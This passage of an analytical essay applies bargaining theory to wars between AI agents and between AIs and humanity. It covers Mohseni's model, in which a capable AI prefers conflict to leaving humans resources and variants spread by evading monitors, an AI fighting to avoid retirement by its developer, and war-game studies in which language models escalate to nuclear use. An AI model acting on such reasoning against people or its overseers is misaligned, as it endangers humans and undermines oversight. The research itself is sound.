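Suppose A could safely settle for a 0.60 chance of the prize but is tempted to insist on 0.75. If B refuses, they fight, and A expects 0.56. Insisting is worthwhile for A if it thinks B is more than about 21 percent likely to give way. If B could safely settle for 0.25 but is tempted to insist on 0.40, insisting is worthwhile for B if it thinks A is more than about 6 percent likely to give way. Both may therefore insist and go to war.

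DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information, so neither of the explanations Powell accepts would cover a war like this. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls it miscoordination and warns that agents better able to commit might be more prone to it.

Such a war is still possible under the theorem of Kalai and colleagues. The theorem shows that peaceful equilibria exist, but there are many of them, and players who submit different lotteries end up fighting. Kalai and colleagues think players who can talk first are fairly likely to choose the same contract. DiGiovanni does not assume that AI agents will reach an equilibrium, since they may misjudge each other's commitments. An agent might even refuse to learn what its rival has committed to, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. If both agents refuse, each may commit without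 knowing the other's commitment.

Agents could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on a fallback procedure in case their first demands clash. But they would have to agree on that procedure too, and if it split the difference between their demands, each agent would have a reason to start with a more extreme one.

The agents could also fail to agree on a lottery even if both wanted a fair result. One might accept only a draw with the same odds as the war, which gives A a 0.70 chance of winning the prize. The other might insist on dividing the savings from avoiding war equally, which gives A a 0.66 chance. If neither program could compromise, they would fight a war that would destroy 0.2 of the prize over a difference of 0.04 in A's chance of winning it.

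## Would war cost AI agents less, and does a model of states fit them?

An AI agent choosing between a lottery and a war has to estimate how much it would lose by fighting. The examples so far mostly assume that war destroys a fifth of the prize. The loss could be much smaller for agents that can restore themselves from backups, and it depends partly on what the agents care about.

### Costs relative to the stakes

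Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so the same losses count for less when the prize is larger. Suppose war costs each side a fixed 20 units. The bargaining range then covers 40 percent of a prize worth 100, but only 0.4 percent of one worth 10,000. In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, so the range covers the same share of the prize however high the stakes are.

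Two agents that agree exactly on the odds can still find a deal in a range of 0.4 percent, but now no split satisfies both if each overestimates its chance of winning by more than 0.2 percentage points. Two evenly matched agents could accept a lottery for the smaller prize even with a 40 percent risk that the custodian would betray them, but for the larger prize they could accept only a 0.4 percent risk.

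High stakes also make an indivisible prize harder to give up. An agent would concede the smaller prize if its chance of winning a war were below 20 percent. It would fight for the larger prize even with a 1 percent chance of winning, because that chance is worth 100 units and the war costs 20.

Patience can have the same effect as high stakes. In Fearon's model of territory that brings military strength, each state suffers a one-time loss from war, and the winner keeps the territory forever. The more the states care about the future, the smaller that loss is relative to the territory's value. Powell points out that for extremely patient states the loss is effectively zero, so even a tiny sudden jump in power can start a war. He thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the benefits.

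Whether that is also more natural for AI agents depends on what they would lose. Losing copies might matter little to them, since an agent with backups in several places could restart its copies once it had the hardware. Losing hardware matters more if the agents are fighting over the hardware itself. If they are fighting over lasting control, the winner can rebuild, and its main loss is time. An agent that values each year 99 percent as highly as the one before loses about 5 percent of the prize to a five-year delay, while an agent that values each year 99.9 percent as highly loses about 0.5 percent.

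If a war has a 10 percent chance of destroying both agents, however, their expected loss is 10 percent of the prize, whatever its size. Powell's version therefore suits a war that might destroy both sides, and fixed costs suit a war that does only repairable damage. Nobody has data on which kind AI agents would fight.

Much of the harm might fall on people instead. Goldstein notes that data centers may be in cities, so an attack on an AI system could kill many civilians, while a system running in the cloud might be immune to biological weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes conflict that is costly by human standards from conflict that is costly by the AIs' own standards. In the bargaining model, d includes only losses that the two sides care about, so if two agents were indifferent to people, d could be close to zero even in a war that was catastrophic for humanity.

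### Spite and unforgivingness

Some preferences make war seem like a small loss to an agent even when it destroys a lot. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two extreme cases. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its goal were to make another agent do as badly as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers.

Milder spite narrows the bargaining range without closing it. Without spite, two evenly matched agents with d = 0.2 could settle on any split between 40:60 and 60:40. If each counted every unit its rival got as half a unit lost to itself, only splits between about 47:53 and 53:47 would be better than war for both. If each counted the rival's gain as a full loss, their goals would be totally opposed and the range would disappear.

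Unforgivingness bears more directly on indivisibility, because an agent that will accept only one particular division of a stock of compute makes the dispute indivisible, even if the stock could be divided chip by chip. Two unforgiving agents that want different divisions behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. A lottery helps only if each agent would accept losing a fair draw as a settlement.

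The Center considers the extreme cases unlikely but describes two ways training might produce something similar. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own score to lower a rival's. Biologists have proposed similar selection pressures to explain how spite evolves. An AI that learns from human preferences might also copy biases that make people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. Developers could look for and remove training environments that reward such behavior, as long as this did not make the agents less competitive.

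### The cost of armed peace

Peace also has costs if each side has to stay armed to keep it, but most bargaining models leave them out. Powell includes them in one of his models and mentions a 2004 model by political scientist Branislav Slantchev as another exception. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment.

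Suppose two agents share a flow of resources worth 1 per period, and each values a period 99 percent as highly as the one before. The whole flow is then worth 100. If they split it evenly and each spends 0.02 per period on arms, peace is worth 48 to each. A war with even odds is worth 50 × (1 − d) to each, where d is the fraction of the flow's value lost to war, because the winner takes everything and no longer needs an army. War is better for both if d is below 0.04, the fraction of the flow they together spend on arms in peacetime.

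The threshold rises if a side can improve its chances by secretly arming for an attack. If secret arming would raise either side's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.55, the threshold is about 0.13 under Powell's condition for very patient parties.

A fixed cost of war makes armed peace even harder for patient agents to keep, because the total cost of arming grows as they give more weight to the future, while the cost of war stays the same. If war in the example above costs each agent 5 units instead of a fraction of the flow, war is worth 45 and peace 48, so they keep the peace. If they value each period 99.9 percent as highly as the one before, war is worth 495 and peace 480, so they fight.

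This argument counts against dividing the prize but not against settling peacefully. If the agents held a fair lottery and the loser disarmed for good, each would expect 50, which is better than either war or an armed split. Agents that could trust such a lottery might prefer it even when the prize was divisible. Agents that could verify each other's disarmament could also split the prize and avoid spending on arms. How much AI agents would have to spend guarding against each other is unknown.

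### When one side can barely hurt the other

The weaker side in a dispute can get good terms if the stronger side needs it or fears the damage it could do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) applies this to humans and AI. In its model, humans and an AI divide a stock of resources, and the AI turns its share into whatever it values. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed. For humans that may be less than they had before AI existed, so a peaceful agreement can still leave them worse off.

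Humans have leverage over an AI that does not care about them if it needs what they supply or if they can inflict losses on it. If the AI needs nothing from them, their only leverage is the losses they can inflict. Mohseni proves that the AI will then prefer a deal that leaves humans better off than before over conflict only if it would lose a larger fraction of its possible output in the conflict than the share of resources humans need.

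If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of all resources, according to the formula for human welfare that Mohseni uses in computations. Suppose people can inflict a loss of 20 units on the AI. If the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources, the loss is 20 percent, so a deal that gives people a tenth is possible, though they might not bargain well enough to get it. If the AI could produce 10,000 units, the loss is only 0.2 percent, and it would rather fight than give up a tenth.

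Mohseni assumes that the losses humans can inflict will not keep up with what AI can produce. The conclusion also depends on how much people need. If people could produce a thousand times as much from the same resources, they would need only 0.1 percent of them, and a threatened loss of 0.2 percent would again be enough. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount.

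Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If the AI's goals are limited and people want only to consume, it can satisfy them with few resources. Mohseni accepts this for such people, but not for people who also want to be able to correct the AI. Mohseni agrees that humans keep what they had if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from them. However, an AI could harm humans without a war by outbidding them for land and energy.

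The disagreement is mainly about goals, and it also applies to a weak AI agent facing a strong one. If the strong agent would always benefit from more resources, the weak one can protect what it has only by being useful or dangerous.

### How well does a model of states fit?

Goldstein applies the bargaining model only to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. Mohseni's results show that the mathematics still holds outside that range, but there it predicts an outcome closer to surrender than to compromise.

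Even comparable powers might not know how to limit a war. Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

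States often solve this problem with focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognize. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, people win a prize if they all guess the same number without talking, and they tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines, the ban on nuclear weapons and the distinction between soldiers and civilians can be focal points. Goldstein argues that these would fail between humans and AIs, because an AI may have no territory or cities, and no civilians whom humans could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own. He suggests creating substitutes, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster.

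Two AI agents would have more in common. Each would have data centers and backups, and they might come to treat deleting backups as a line neither should cross. Without focal points, war would be more destructive. In the bargaining model, this raises d and widens the range of deals, so it does not make war more attractive, as long as the agents themselves would suffer the damage. But a war that starts for some other reason could become total.

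A more basic difficulty is that the model treats each side as a single actor. Goldstein replies that AIs could form something like a government, which would make decisions by online poll and punish disobedient members with cyberattacks. They could also fight a civil or guerrilla war without a government. Copies of one system that share a goal might even coordinate better than the people of any state.

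Variants are harder to treat as one party. In another part of Mohseni's model, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If an aligned variant leaves humans 10 percent, a variant that leaves them nothing will spread unless monitors take away at least 10 percent of its resources on average. If monitors catch it half the time and take 15 percent, the average penalty is only 7.5 percent. A rival that made a deal with today's AIs could later face successors that did not want to keep the deal.

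AI agents may also act for human leaders who have interests of their own. Powell analyzes a state with two factions, one in power, and his model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, so that the rival state would give up as much as 60 percent of the prize to avoid a war. Whichever faction rules gets 90 percent of what its state has. The present leaders have a 50 percent chance of staying in power if there is peace, and 90 percent if they win a war. They compare two options:

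- In peace, they expect half of whatever their state gets: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
- If they fight, their state expects 0.4 of the prize, and they expect 82 percent of that, or about 0.33.

The leaders will accept peace only if their state gets about 66 percent of the prize, which is more than the rival will give. So they go to war, although their state as a whole would do better to settle.

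A fair lottery would not tempt the leaders either, because it would be worth only 0.25 to them unless winning it made their position as secure as winning a war would. Powell treats this as a commitment problem between the factions, because the other faction cannot commit to compensating the leaders once it takes over. Leaders who sent AI agents to fight for them could face the same choice, and so could a version of an AI that expected its developer to retire it in peacetime.

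There have been no wars between AIs, or between AIs and humans, so nobody can check any of this against past cases. Goldstein adds that the lack of a record would make it hard to agree on the odds. Test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war, and many people might assume that humans would certainly win.

Mohseni defends the use of bargaining theory by pointing out that it requires little. The two parties must be able to have different preferences, each must be able to affect how well the other does, and the division between them must depend on what each would get without an agreement. They do not have to resemble states or negotiate explicitly, and using the theory requires no claim about what goes on inside an AI. This is a good answer to the objection that AIs are too unlike governments. It does not supply values for p and d, and it leaves open whether real systems have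 preferences stable enough for the model to predict their behavior.

### Conflict games with language models

Researchers have begun to study this by having language models play against each other. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early simulation in which eight countries run by language models chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war, during a 14-day crisis. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

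Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with four models. In each period a player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best result for a player was to attack alone, followed by peace, then a mutual attack, and last being attacked without attacking. There were 80 games of each kind:

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
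|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

Across all versions, GPT-5 ended up at war in 96.3 percent of its games and Anthropic's Sonnet in 32.5 percent. When the players could exchange messages, GPT-5 sometimes proposed that both sides announce any attack one period ahead. This is some evidence that AI agents could invent their own limits, although the promises were not binding. Chupilkin's players had no prize to divide and could not make offers.

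In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The rules probably explain part of this. The two sides competed over a territory score in which one side's gain was the other's loss, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Territory could shift gradually, so the prize was divisible, but a player had little to gain by conceding any of it. In scenarios about a coming shift in power, the models always reasoned about acting before the balance changed, as Powell's theory predicts. But in at least one of those scenarios, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come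 again.

Payne also found that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. A deadline can change what a rational player should do, and the scenarios also differed in other ways. Still, a rival that judged GPT-5.2 by its earlier restraint would have badly underestimated its chance of winning.

*Age of LLM* (2026) comes closest to winner-take-all stakes. In this one-on-one war game, a win earns 3 points and a draw earns 1. The models accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefires. Refusing was usually sensible because, if a loss earns nothing, fighting earns more on average than a draw whenever a player's chance of winning is above a third. At even odds, fighting earns an average of 1.5 points. The one model that accepted peace was facing a nuclear launch that it could not match in time.

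War usually destroys value, but here peace does, because the players get 2 points in total if they draw and 3 if one of them wins. The low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that models would fight a war that was costly to both.

Language models can also fail to agree on how to share something divisible. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), models bargained on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles over how to divide road space. They reached agreement in 99.26 percent of cases when both sides had fair objectives, but in only 31.85 percent when both had aggressive ones.

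None of these experiments compares a divisible prize with an indivisible one, or lets the players settle by a binding lottery. A researcher could test the effects of both by giving models the same costly war and one of three sets of peaceful options: any split of the prize, one side conceding all of it, or a binding lottery for all of it. If Powell is right, the lottery should prevent most of the wars that occur when one side has to concede everything.
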